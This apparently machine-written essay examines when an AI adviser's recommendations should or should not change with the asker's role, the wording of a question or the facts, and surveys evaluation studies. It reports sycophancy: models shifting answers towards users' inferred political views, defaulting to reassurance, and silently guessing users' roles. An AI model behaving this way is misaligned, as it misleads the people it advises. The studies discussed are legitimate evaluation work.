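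Most people would advise the professor to decline, which seems to favour actualism. Possibilists reply that good advice can differ from what the person ought to do. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. Doug Portmore argues similarly that an adviser's duty depends on the best the adviser can do, while the professor's depends on the best she can do. *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009), a blog post about this argument, replies that advice is irrelevant. A well-meaning onlooker who knew the professor's habits would be exasperated to see her accept, which suggests the decision itself is bad.

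The dispute matters for role-dependent advice because the regulator has to predict the firm's future conduct, while the firm can choose it. The adviser can tell the regulator that firms often ignore test results, so the rule should force them to publish the results. It should not simply tell the firm the same thing about itself, since the firm is free to fix the problems the tests find. In *Knowing Yourself*, Baker points out that people also have to predict their own behaviour, so someone who often overeats shouldn't keep junk food at home. But a bad habit doesn't justify the wrongs it leads to, and people who treat their own future choices as fixed ignore options they have. Baker concludes that common-sense morality is inconsistent on this point.

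Jackson and Pargetter's solution is to relate each "ought" to a set of options. In a passage Baker quotes, they find nothing puzzling in "incompatible prescriptions out of different sets of options". If the firm can only choose between testing and not testing, it ought not to test, given what it would do afterwards. If its options include testing and then fixing the problems, it ought to do that. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) reproduces their argument that the professor can still do everything she ought. If she agrees and writes the review, it is false that she would have failed to write it, so she no longer has that reason to decline.

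Without settling the philosophical dispute, an adviser can tell the firm to take the test and fix any problems it reveals, but not to take the test if the firm won't fix them. The adviser can also suggest a contract that makes the results public, which would give the firm a strong reason to fix the problems.

Suppose that testing and acting on the results would be worth 10 more to the firm than not testing, and that testing and ignoring the results would be worth 20 less. Without a contract that binds it to act on the results, the firm should test only if it is more than two-thirds likely to do so. That likelihood is a question of fact, so the adviser should give the firm and the regulator the same estimate, even if the firm finds it insulting.

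### One plan, two recommendations

Two askers with exactly the same options, aims and powers can also have reason to follow different recommendations. This follows from an idea that the economist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, now called correlated equilibrium. Suppose that two rival developers, A and B, each have to choose between launching a product now and waiting a month. Their profits depend on both choices:

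| | B waits | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 2, B earns 7 |
| **A launches** | A earns 7, B earns 2 | both earn 0 |

Game theorists call this a game of chicken. Each firm does best by launching while the other waits, but if both launch, a price war wipes out their profits.

The firms hire the same adviser, who picks one of three plans at random with equal probability. Under one plan both firms wait, under another only A launches, and under the last only B launches. The adviser explains this procedure to both firms but tells each firm only its own recommendation.

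If A hears "launch", it knows that B has heard "wait". Launching earns A 7 and waiting would earn 6, so A should launch. If A hears "wait", B is equally likely to have heard either word. Waiting earns A 6 or 2, an average of 4, while launching would earn 7 or 0, an average of 3.5, so A should wait. The same reasoning applies to B, so both firms have good reason to comply, even though they get opposite recommendations two times in three.

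Each firm earns 5 on average. Without an adviser, if both used the same strategy, the only stable one would be to wait with probability two thirds, and each would earn about 4.7. So an adviser can serve both firms well by giving them different advice, without telling either anything false. This result assumes that both firms trust the random draw, and it covers only their profits. Customers might prefer the price war, and competition law may forbid rivals from coordinating this way.

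### Showing each client the other's advice

An AI model may advise a regulator and the firms it regulates at the same time. Lawyers generally can't represent both sides in a dispute, so it is reasonable to ask whether one model can serve both honestly. The model passes a disclosure test if it could show each client the advice it gave the other.

In the cost example, the regulator and the firm could read each other's advice without finding a figure that contradicted their own. The regulator would read that a firm gains 10 and loses 30 by testing alone, which explains why few firms volunteer and strengthens the case for a rule. The firm would read that the rule saves the public 100 and costs it 40. If the adviser had lied to the firm that the risk was 0.4%, the two could discover the lie by comparing their advice.

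But the adviser can't always reveal everything. In the game of chicken, when both firms hear "wait", the plan works only because neither knows what the other has heard. If A learned that B would wait, A would launch and earn 7 instead of 6. The adviser could toss a coin to decide which firm launches, and that plan would work even with full disclosure, but each firm would earn only 4.5 on average. A firm may also have confided how long a delay it could tolerate, or shared in-house results that justify a different estimate of its risk.

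The disclosure test should therefore check for contradictions that a difference in evidence can't explain. It shouldn't fail an adviser merely because disclosure would spoil a client's plans.

Clients can't make this comparison themselves. Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that a user who gets a balanced answer can't know that someone else got a partisan one. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, in which otherwise identical scripted users revealed a political view in small talk and then asked a question. On abortion, GPT-5.5 moved towards every user's position, while Grok 4.3 moved only towards conservatives'. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position for 35% of strongly conservative users and for almost nobody else.

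A regulator's job carries its own powers and duties, so it justifies such differences more readily than a political view does. On climate change, where the question was mostly factual, five of the six systems gave every user the same firm answer. This suggests models can give users the same facts whatever their politics, although climate science is far more settled than the question of how well a safety test works.

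An adviser could pass the disclosure test and still serve one side better than another. When Spangher and colleagues asked AI models how proposed federal rules should change, the models' feedback agreed with up to 68% of the claims made by government commenters, but with as little as 26% of those made by labour unions. The skew remained when the models wrote as particular kinds of commenter. Some claims deserve agreement more than others, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean worse advice. But a union that relied on such a model might get advice that did not contradict what others were told but left out the union's best arguments.

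### Stated roles and guessed roles

Because a person's role can justify many differences in advice, it can also make sycophancy look legitimate. A model may expect developers to dislike testing and advise against it for that reason. An evaluator can check for this by including a developer who wants strict rules and a regulator who dislikes them, which separates role from opinion much as Fu and colleagues separated political identity from opinion. If the advice to developers changed with their opinions while the costs stayed the same, their role would not explain the change.

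Many people don't state their role when they ask for advice, and a model may guess it from their writing style. In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user asking what colour a football is. Someone who writes "color" probably means the brown American ball, while someone who writes "colour" probably means a black and white one. To detect such guessing, they rewrite a question in another group's style without changing its meaning and check whether the answers differ by more than chance. They approve of the football guess but not of a model that teaches users differently according to their apparent social background. They also suggest asking whether users know about the guessing and have agreed to it.

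Suppose an adviser infers from the phrase "compliance costs" that the asker works for a developer, and this inference is right four times in five. If the adviser answers as if to a developer without saying so, one in five of these askers gets advice meant for someone in a different role and has no way to notice. The adviser could instead ask for the asker's role, or give both answers and state which role each is for.

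A model can also use a guess based on one topic to shape its answers on another. In Timoneda's experiment, Grok inferred users' general ideology from their views on abortion and adjusted its answers on gun control, which they had not mentioned. The effects on users are largely unknown. *Tailored to you* (2026), a long-term study of personalised AI models, instructed the models not to speculate about users, and lists the effects of such inferences as an important gap.

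No published experiment appears to vary only whether a regulator or a developer asks a question about AI policy. In the closest work, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play a regulator, a developer and a user, each with separate payoffs. When users trust AI in their basic game, a developer who follows the safety rules earns 3.5. One who breaks them earns 4 under a lenient regulator and 2.5 under a strict one, so following the rules earns more on average if the chance of a strict regulator is above one third. The experiment shows how models act in these roles but doesn't test how they advise people who hold them.

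An evaluator could test this directly with the cost example by giving a model the same costs and safety-test trial results every time, varying whether a regulator or a firm is asking, and requesting the recommendation and the probability of an incident separately. Only the recommendation should change. The experiment would also need cases in which the firm's interests favour testing. If testing alone cost the firm only 5, it should test even on selfish grounds, because it would gain 10. A model that still advised against testing would be reacting to the word "developer" rather than the figures.

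## When more than one recommendation is acceptable

Suppose an official asks an adviser twice, in different words, which of two safety tests to require, and gets a different answer each time. The official's role and aims are the same, and the change in wording gives the adviser no relevant information. If one test is better for this official, one of the answers is wrong, but perhaps neither test is better.

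Standard theories of rational choice seldom allow for more than one acceptable recommendation, because they assume that preferences are complete. For any two options, a person must prefer the first, prefer the second, or be exactly indifferent. McKenzie and colleagues deny that rationality requires complete preferences. If it did, everyone would need an exact price for every hat. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20, and no more precisely than that. If offered $14 for it, this person has no preference between keeping the hat and selling it.

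### Unranked options and equally good options

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. A person who was exactly indifferent between the hat and $14 would prefer $14.10 to the hat, but the person with the vague valuation still can't choose between them. By the small-improvement test, two options were not equally good if a slightly better version of one still doesn't beat the other.

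The test can mislead when a person merely lacks information. Someone who can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier still can't tell after a sock is added to one, even though one of them is heavier. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish between a person whose values leave two options unranked and a person who can't work out which option fits their values better. A better-informed adviser can help the second person. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incomplete preferences, and conclude that they need not threaten the possibility of rational choice.

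A numerical example from McKenzie and colleagues fits the safety test well. Suppose the official scores each possible test on safety and speed of release, and thinks a point of safety is worth between two and three points of speed.

| Test | Safety | Speed | Total if safety counts double | Total if safety counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thorough** | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Light** | 4 | 6 | 14 | 18 |
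| **Fast light** | 4 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 19.5 |

The thorough test beats the light one at every weight in the official's range. Against the fast light test, the thorough test loses by half a point if safety counts double and wins by half a point if safety counts triple, so the official's values don't rank these two. Raising the fast test's speed from 7.5 to 7.6 still leaves them unranked. Its speed would have to exceed 8 for it to win at every weight, or fall below 7 for it to lose at every weight. By contrast, an official who weighted safety at exactly 2.5 would be indifferent between the two tests at a speed of 7.5 and would prefer the fast one at 7.6.

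The permissible set consists of the options for which no other option is better, given the asker's aims and evidence. Here it contains the thorough test and the fast light test, but not the ordinary light test. An adviser would therefore be wrong to recommend the ordinary light test under any wording of the question, however vague the official's values are.

### Looking at one choice through several frames

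The official in this example knows roughly, but not exactly, how to trade safety against speed. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, call this value imprecision. They distinguish it from value conflict, in which a person accepts two ways of ranking the options but has no principle for reconciling them. Their example is Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between supporting his mother and leaving to fight the Nazis. A legislator could face a similar conflict if she ranks a compulsory test above having no rule when she considers public safety, but ranks having no rule first when she considers people's freedom to sell what they build.

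The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2022 that people in such conflicts can rationally prefer different things under different descriptions. One of his examples is Agamemnon, whose fleet can't sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

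Bermúdez argues that no single value covers everything at stake in a decision like this. Each frame makes some reasons vivid and almost hides others, so anyone who wants to consider them all has to use more than one frame. This may produce conflicting preferences, which Bermúdez considers rational because they come from a rational way of thinking about the problem.

Most of the relevant criticism targets the last step. *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, a 2022 commentary, objects that Agamemnon knows both descriptions refer to the same outcome, so he can't confine each preference to its own description. Other commentators see an ordinary trade-off in which Agamemnon has to weigh an aspect of the sacrifice he likes against one he abhors. One can also agree that trying out several frames improves people's reasoning without agreeing that the conflicting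 preferences are rational.

Sher and McKenzie defend Bermúdez's conclusion on different grounds. If two ways of valuing the options conflict and nothing reconciles them, the options may be unranked, and then a person can choose differently under different descriptions without ever choosing a worse option. This seems the safest version of the argument, since it doesn't require anyone to hold contradictory preferences about one act. It doesn't explain how a person should combine conflicting values, and Sher and McKenzie admit that the leading formal theories don't either.

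Even Bermúdez's own version would not excuse most advisers whose recommendations change with the wording. He asks people to consider several frames within one deliberation. An adviser that discusses only public protection when an aide writes "test" and only delay when an aide writes "block" considers only one frame each time.

Ordinary people are divided about whether it is reasonable to switch choices when the same problem is described differently. McKenzie and colleagues showed participants both versions of a disease problem and asked how reasonable it was to choose differently between them, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.4 overall and 1.3 among those who had switched. Ratings hardly changed when participants read an argument that such problems allow several reasonable perspectives, together with an argument for description invariance. In two 1993 experiments that they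 cite, 69% and 47% of the people who had switched said they should have treated both versions alike.

### Should the adviser name every acceptable option?

Sher and McKenzie consider it neither good nor bad if wording decides the official's single choice between the thorough test and the fast, light one. Advice complicates this because the official makes the choice but the adviser answers the question. Suppose the adviser recommends the thorough test when asked about "testing" and the fast one when asked about "blocking". Neither recommendation is an error. But whoever drafted the question has in effect chosen the policy, while the official believes the adviser found a reason for it. A lobbyist who discovered the pattern could exploit it by supplying the question.

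The main argument for a duty to name the permissible set is that recommending a single option can imply something false. "Require the thorough test" normally implies that the thorough test is better than the alternatives, and here it isn't. The official might also have a good way to choose that the adviser lacks, such as a vote or a public consultation. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that if the values of the options don't determine the rational choice without AI, AI assistance doesn't change that. An adviser that presents a single winner in such a case claims to have identified a uniquely rational choice, which is impossible.

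There are reasons to resist a general duty to list acceptable options, though. In *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, Tenenbaum calls it an appealing view that a person may choose any option that isn't worse than another. On that view, an official who asks for one acceptable plan and gets one has no complaint. Many choices, such as the title of a memo, are also too small to justify a list. Such a duty would also let an adviser avoid taking a position by calling every difficult question a matter of values, even when the evidence clearly favours one side.

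The adviser may also fail to recognise the set of acceptable recommendations. Wang (2025) argues in *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?* that AI agents built to optimise several objectives can't identify choices between incommensurable options, where neither option is better and the two aren't equally good. With the scores in the table, an optimiser that gives safety a fixed weight of 2.8 will always rank the thorough test above the fast light one. Another optimiser might use no weights and discard an option only if an alternative is at least as good on both scores and better on one. If the only options were the thorough test and the ordinary light test, it would keep the light test, which the official's values rule out. Repeating the comparison at safety weights of 2 and 3 would give the right answer. A language model doesn't have to work like either optimiser. It can write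 that neither option is better, but that doesn't show that it will do so in the right cases.

When the stakes are high and a recommendation depends on a value judgement that the asker hasn't made, it seems defensible to require the adviser to name that judgement and the main alternative. The adviser can still recommend something. For example, it could say, "I would choose the thorough test, but the fast one is better if you think a point of safety is worth less than two and a half points of speed." This takes one sentence and lets the official overrule the adviser.

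### A series of acceptable steps

Choices that are acceptable one at a time can add up to a loss. The best-known arguments for this are money pumps. *Money-Pump Arguments* sets out the standard version for someone who prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. This person trades A for C, then C for B, and then pays to exchange B for A, ending up with A again but less money.

Someone with incomplete preferences can suffer a similar loss without any such cycle. Suppose the official's country already has the thorough test, which scores 5 for safety and 5 for speed. An aide asks about delays, the adviser recommends the fast light test, and the country adopts it. A year later another aide asks about dangerous releases, and the adviser recommends going back to thorough testing. The laboratory has since lost staff, so thorough testing would now score only 4.8 for speed. It still isn't worse than the fast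 light test, because it scores 0.3 higher if safety counts triple. But after both changes the country has the same safety as before and slower releases, so by the official's own values it is worse off than if it had done nothing.

Some theorists conclude that a rational person must have complete preferences. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, replies that people can protect themselves by keeping the status quo unless they are offered an unambiguous improvement. The official would then have kept the thorough test from the start. This rule works, but it strongly favors whichever policy came first. A country with no safety test would never adopt one if its values did not rank having a test against having none.

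A less conservative approach lets the official adopt the fast light test but not then switch to the slower thorough test, because the official could have kept something better. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* defends a choice rule that protects people from such losses without making their preferences complete. Critics respond that an official who refuses to switch now acts as if they prefer the fast test, so the rule gradually fills in the missing preferences. The paper argues that this filling in is limited by the number of options the person can't compare with one another, and that none occurs if no new options appear.

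The argument from sequences therefore supports paying attention to earlier choices more than it supports having complete preferences. The forum post *there are no coherence theorems* similarly disputes the claim that anyone who avoids being exploited must act as if they were maximising a single score.

Both remedies require the adviser to remember what came before, which is a practical problem for an AI. Two aides may ask in separate conversations, and a model that starts each conversation afresh can't tell that its second recommendation wastefully undoes the first. It should therefore ask which rule is in force and what that rule replaced. The answers can justify different advice to officials who otherwise have identical aims. *Choices without preferences* (2025) uses a rational analysis of choice with incomplete preferences to explain why people tend to stick with the status quo, which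 psychologists often treat as a bias.

### Contested questions in HARDCHOICES

*Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested AI models on policy questions chosen because a reasonable person could take either side. For example, a country could allow and regulate sex work, as New Zealand and Germany do, or criminalise buying it, as Sweden does. It could close its nuclear power stations, as Germany has, or keep running them, as France does. The models answered on a five-point scale from support for one policy to support for the other, with indifference in the middle. They rarely chose indifference and their answers were often incoherent, but when they took a side, they agreed with one another to a remarkable degree.

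The incoherence is evidence that many of the models' stated positions are not settled views. It doesn't show that any particular answer was wrong, since the questions were selected for having two defensible answers. It also doesn't show that both answers were acceptable for a given asker, because reasonable people can disagree even when each person's own values settle the question. For example, a French minister and a German minister may have complete and opposite preferences about nuclear power, and an adviser who gave each minister both answers would be wrong once with each. To find the permissible set, an evaluator would have to specify whose aims the advice should serve, which a bare question about nuclear power leaves open.

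The answer scale also let a model report indifference, by choosing the midpoint, but not an inability to rank the policies. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) distinguishes these in people by letting them select more than one option. Forcing a choice may itself produce inconsistency. In experiments with real goods, *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues) found that people who could postpone a decision at a small cost were generally more consistent in the choices they did make than people who always had to choose. Models may differ from people in this respect. The scale also only partly excuses inconsistent answers, because a model with no view could have chosen the midpoint every time and been perfectly coherent.

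As with gain and loss wording, many of the changes may be small. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) examined 30 cases in which three ways of asking about a political stance had produced conflicting results. Of the 90 assessments, 22 involved only weak agreement or disagreement, and in three the AI judge had assigned the wrong label. The study concludes that such conflicts don't necessarily mean the underlying stance is unstable.

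An evaluator could learn more by stating the official's aims, offering "neither is better" as an answer, and then gradually improving one option. Given the scores in the table, either recommendation is acceptable when the fast test scores 7.5 or 7.6 for speed. At 8.5, a model should recommend the fast test under every wording, and switching is a mistake that can't be justified by incomplete preferences.

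Agreement between models deserves as much attention as their incoherence. If most models favour the same one of two acceptable policies, officials in many countries will get the same recommendation however they phrase the question. Those models would score perfectly on a consistency test, but the officials would know no more about the other policy than if the recommendation had depended on their wording.

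## Advice that stays the same when it should change

Tests that only reword questions can't detect missed changes, where the advice stays the same even though a relevant difference calls for another answer. The worst-affected advisers, such as one that always recommends waiting for more research, even score well on these tests. Developers can cause this problem by accident, because training a model to resist pressure from users can also make it less responsive to evidence.

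The earlier cost figures show how much damage can result when advice fails to change as it should. With public costs of $10 billion for an incident and $40 million for the delay, the rule is worthwhile only if testing cuts the chance of an incident by more than 0.4 percentage points.

| Testing cuts the risk by | Benefit to the public | Best advice | Net effect of requiring the test |
|---|---|---|---|
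| **1 point** | 100 | require it | +60 |
| **0.5 points** | 50 | require it | +10 |
| **0.3 points** | 30 | don't require it | −10 |
| **0.1 points** | 10 | don't require it | −30 |

An adviser that recommends the rule in all four cases gains the public 30 in total. An adviser that usually picks the best option, but gives the wrong answer one time in twenty depending on the wording, gains the public 64.5 on average. A consistency test would still rank the first adviser higher.

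### Tests that expect a change

CheckList, a method for testing language software that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, includes two kinds of test that apply here. In an invariance test, the tester changes something irrelevant, and the output should stay the same. For example, a program that rates the mood of tweets about airlines should give the same rating if the tweet names a different city. In a directional test, the tester changes something relevant and specifies which way the output should move. For example, adding "You are lame" to the tweet should not make the rating more positive.

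Directional tests suit policy advice because the evaluator doesn't need to know the right answer to either question. A longer queue at the only laboratory that can run a safety test weakens the case for requiring the test, whether or not the case was good before.

But a change in the facts can weaken the case for a rule without changing the advice. If testing cuts the risk by a full point, the rule is worth 100 to the public, so the advice should stay the same when the cost of delay rises from 40 to 70. The evaluator should therefore vary a fact over a wide range and look for the point where the recommendation switches. In the table, it should switch once, at about 0.4 points. With vaguer figures, the evaluator may not know where the switch belongs, but can still expect the advice to switch only once, somewhere between a test that prevents almost every incident and a test that prevents none.

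Some later studies use both kinds of test, including the one that replaced AI safety judges' strict policy with a lenient one. Others use only the first. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) checks whether a model identifies the same moral features in a story after changes that shouldn't matter morally. This avoids relying on an AI judge to decide which answers are correct, since the judge would need the ability being tested. However, a model that found the same features in every story would also pass this test.

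### The same strategy for every company

The best-known evidence that strategic advice can stay the same when it should change comes from business. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Harvard Business Review, March 2026), Romasanta, Thomas and Levina use "trendslop" to mean advice that follows management fashion instead of the company's circumstances. They had seven AI models choose between two strategies in each of seven dilemmas, such as whether to compete by being different or by being cheaper, and whether to use technology to support workers or replace them. Across about 15,000 simulations, they varied the type of company, from start-ups to conglomerates.

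The models favoured the same option on most of the dilemmas, regardless of the company. They preferred standing out from competitors over offering low prices, supporting workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study, reports that detailed company descriptions reduced these preferences only modestly. A marketing newsletter, Weekly AI Marketing Brief, puts the shift at about 11%. The newsletter doesn't specify whether one recommendation in nine changed or the models' average preference moved by 11 points, so the figure is a rough guide.

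A small shift is a failure only if the companies' circumstances called for a larger one. *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the researchers expected advice that responded to the details to be more varied. But if nearly all the companies would have done better by differentiating themselves, nearly uniform advice was correct. More damagingly, the models preferred long-term strategies even where short-term measures could be critical for survival. A company that will run out of cash in six weeks, for example, has a clear reason to prioritize short-term measures.

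In many cases the models' preferences also stayed the same when the question was reworded or asked for pros and cons. This consistency would pass a framing test, but Romasanta and colleagues present it as a sign of bias. Both judgments can be correct, since a model may rightly ignore the wording while failing to consider the company's situation. The researchers suggest that models have learned good associations with words like "augmentation" and bad ones with words like "commoditization". If so, the uniform advice may be partly a framing effect that rewording doesn't reveal when every version of the question uses the same labels. Replacing "commoditization" with "selling a standard product at the lowest price" would help to test this.

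When the models didn't have to choose between the strategies, they often recommended both. This is another way to give everyone the same answer, because advice like "Require a test, but keep it light and consult industry" would fit almost any question about AI policy.

Advice that follows a constant rule can also give opposite answers about the same policy. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports a study of 11 models and more than 7,500 queries. When asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models said yes 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new. A model that always favours the status quo would tell a country with a safety test to keep it and a country without one not to introduce it.

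That difference could be legitimate, since abandoning a plan has drawbacks and an existing plan has at least proved feasible. Whether these reasons justify a gap of 36 percentage points depends on the plans. An evaluator could test this by stating the drawbacks of switching and then improving the new plan until switching is clearly better despite them.

### Comments on US rules

In their study of federal rulemaking, Spangher and colleagues found that models spread their comments almost evenly across a proposal's provisions, while people concentrated on a few. They gave models the proposals from 558 rulemakings, asked how each should change, and compared the replies with the comments people had submitted. The models commented on 78% to 99% of a proposal's provisions, compared with 46% for people.

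Commenting on everything is not necessarily a fault. People skip provisions partly because reading them takes time, and an official who wants a thorough review may prefer the model's version. The benchmark measures how closely the model's comments resemble real ones, not whether the real ones were right.

The models focused on much the same issues whether they wrote as a labour union, a company or another kind of commenter. This is harder to excuse, because these commenters, like regulators and developers, have different aims. In the full set of public comments, 63% of industry's claims were mainly about economics, and 67% of law firms' claims were mainly about legal issues. In the benchmark, about three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. Assigning a role changed which side a model took more than it changed which arguments it used.

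The models also rarely rejected a proposal. Of GPT-5-mini's claims, 86% recommended modifying something and 5% opposed the proposal, compared with 44% and 30% of people's claims. The question may have caused some of this difference, because "How should it change?" suggests that some version of the rule will go ahead, whereas the law invites the public to submit any views. To test the models more fairly, an evaluator could include proposals with a fatal flaw, such as a safety test that no AI model could fail, and ask whether to adopt the rule at all.

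Giving GPT-5 facts drawn from people's comments on other rules raised the share of its claims that matched a real comment from 18% to 25%, while assigning roles raised it only to 20%. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lacked information more than instructions. So an adviser may fail to change its advice because it doesn't know what makes a case different, even if it would respond correctly once told. The most capable model they tested was GPT-5, at a low reasoning setting, so current models may do better.

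### Reassurance for every problem

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models adapt their approach to personal problems. The study collected 1,280 situations described on Reddit, from 14 kinds of advice forum, and compared human replies with those of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An AI judge sorted the replies into five approaches: constructive support, constructive challenge, neutral practical help, comfort that undermines the person's own judgement, and harsh criticism that offers no way forward. Constructive support made up 91.3% to 99.8% of the models' replies, depending on the model, but 46.2% of the human ones.

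To measure variety, Kumar and colleagues calculate an effective number of approaches from the share p of replies that use each one:

N = exp(−Σ p ln p).

N is 1 if every reply uses the same approach and 5 if all five approaches are equally common. N was between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models and 3.87 for people.

A supportive reply can still tell someone to leave a job, so a consistently supportive approach doesn't prove that the recommendations were constant. The approach matters most when someone needs to hear that they are wrong. For example, an official who wants to scrap a safety test because of a misread figure needs a correction more than encouragement.

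Kumar and colleagues traced the preference for reassurance to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, constructive support rose from 27% of replies before this training to 74% after it. They then trained versions of the assistant to imitate human replies, which raised N from 2.3 to at least 4.1, about the same as for people, but made the advice worse. In 199 situations where the human reply had challenged the person constructively, 57% to 68% of these versions' replies were harsh criticism that offered no way forward. When 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked the replies, they placed those from each imitation model above the original assistant's only about a quarter of the time.

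Variety is therefore a poor target, because a model that picked one of the five approaches at random would score a perfect 5. Kumar and colleagues also use a better measure, which compares how often a model pushes back when the situation warrants it with how often it pushes back when the situation doesn't. The imitation models pushed back in 53% to 56% of the cases that warranted it and in 12% to 15% of those that didn't. Evaluators need both rates, because a model that never pushed back would avoid all unwarranted pushback but fail in every case that warranted it.

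The most successful training started with replies the model had written using human replies as a guide, then rewarded quality. In a second study, 159 raters expected the trained model's advice to help more in the long run than the original model's, but they also saw more potential for harm in it. Kumar and colleagues also found that simple classifiers, given the model's internal activity, picked the right approach more often than the model did in its replies. Unlike the models commenting on federal rules, this one seems to have contained useful information that it didn't use in its replies.

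### Dilemmas without an agreed answer

Almost everyone would agree that a company about to run out of cash should think about the short term, but in moral dilemmas people often disagree about whether a difference in circumstances should matter. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) introduces Contextual MoralChoice, a dataset of 302 such dilemmas, each of which gives a reason to break a moral rule. In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader.

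An AI model helped rewrite the dilemmas in up to three ways. One version spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, another describes the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaces strangers with someone close, such as the reader's family. For each version, Sauter and Schirmer calculated

shift = P(model breaks the rule | new version) − P(model breaks the rule | original).

They estimated each probability from 60 answers, using three question formats, both orders of the options and ten repeats of each combination, so that format and order would not distort the comparison. Almost all of the 22 models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that usually obeyed the rule in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

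Whether these shifts are legitimate depends on the version. Someone whose family is among the hostages has an agent-relative reason to save them, so a shift is easy to defend. Spelling out a benefit adds information only if the original left it unclear. A description of "terrified screams" doesn't change how many lives are at stake, though it may indicate how much the victims are suffering. Someone who thinks only the number of lives matters would call a shift in response to family ties spurious, while someone who thinks loyalty matters might say the advice should have shifted if it didn't.

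Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes, so some of the movement might have come from adding any detail at all. But that would not easily explain why nearly all the models moved in the same direction.

They also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People's answers shifted by 12 points for family ties, 11 for vivid suffering and 8 for explicit benefits, whereas most models responded most strongly to explicit benefits. How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't predict how closely its shifts matched theirs. GPT-4o-mini matched people on 65% of the originals, while OpenHermes, an older open model, matched them on only 35%. Yet OpenHermes's shifts followed people's more closely for explicit benefits (a correlation of 0.52, against 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini) and vivid suffering (0.61 against 0.50), though less closely for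 family ties (0.18 against 0.28).

With only 20 dilemmas, correlations below about 0.45 could easily arise by chance, so this is weak evidence about which model responds most like people. It is still a good reason not to infer one kind of agreement from the other. For example, a model could agree with a ministry about today's safety test but disagree about what should happen if the queue doubled.

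### Three goals for sensitivity

Sauter and Schirmer describe three possible goals for how sensitive a model should be. One is for models to refuse to answer moral dilemmas. Such a model would pass every test of whether its answers stay the same. Sauter and Schirmer consider refusal insufficient because users can find ways around it and because models that help with decisions need to handle moral questions.

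Another goal is for models to apply the same rules however someone presents the case. This appeals to institutions that have to treat like cases alike, but such a model might treat a routine action and an emergency the same way. The remaining goal is for models to respond to context as people do. But people favour their own groups and disagree with one another, so it is unclear whose responses a model should copy.

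Consistency and human-like sensitivity are less opposed than they seem. Treating like cases alike requires deciding which differences matter, and people's responses can help decide that. But people may respond to details they would not defend as relevant on reflection, such as a vivid description of screams. An evaluator could show them the case with and without such a detail, side by side, and ask whether the difference should matter.

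The asker could also decide. A ministry might tell its adviser to give accidents abroad the same weight as accidents at home. Sauter and Schirmer think this can work for institutions with fixed policies, but that it is unrealistic to expect individuals to spell out a complete moral framework. That is a fair objection to asking for everything in advance, but it is weaker if the adviser asks only about the value judgement the recommendation depends on.

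Developers may be able to adjust a model's sensitivity to context directly. Sauter and Schirmer could strengthen or weaken the shifts in one small Llama model by adding or subtracting a pattern of internal activity, though this lowered scores on other benchmarks by 1 to 3 percentage points. Developers could use the technique to implement any of these views about context, but they would need other grounds for choosing one.

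### Varying what matters and what doesn't

*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas et al., Nature, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which means giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. An evaluator could tell the two apart by varying many features of a scenario and checking which ones affect the model's answers, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's co-authors teaches.

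Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when planning a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. If a model still condemns the lie when it is for a surprise party, it has missed a legitimate change. Excusing the lie only on Tuesdays would be a spurious change. A single set of scenarios can expose both failures.

The scenarios also have to be new. Haas and colleagues worry that a model may reproduce patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the problem, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that novelty makes a difference. AI models generally did better than people without expertise in ethics on existing moral scenarios, but several did worse than people at spotting the relevant features in new scenarios that hid them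 among irrelevant details.

Haas and colleagues accept that moral norms vary between cultures and suggest that different cultures may need different tests. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring structural conditions for competence before anyone agrees on which values a model should have. This avoids using people's answers as the standard, but it would not settle whether family ties should count in a particular dilemma.

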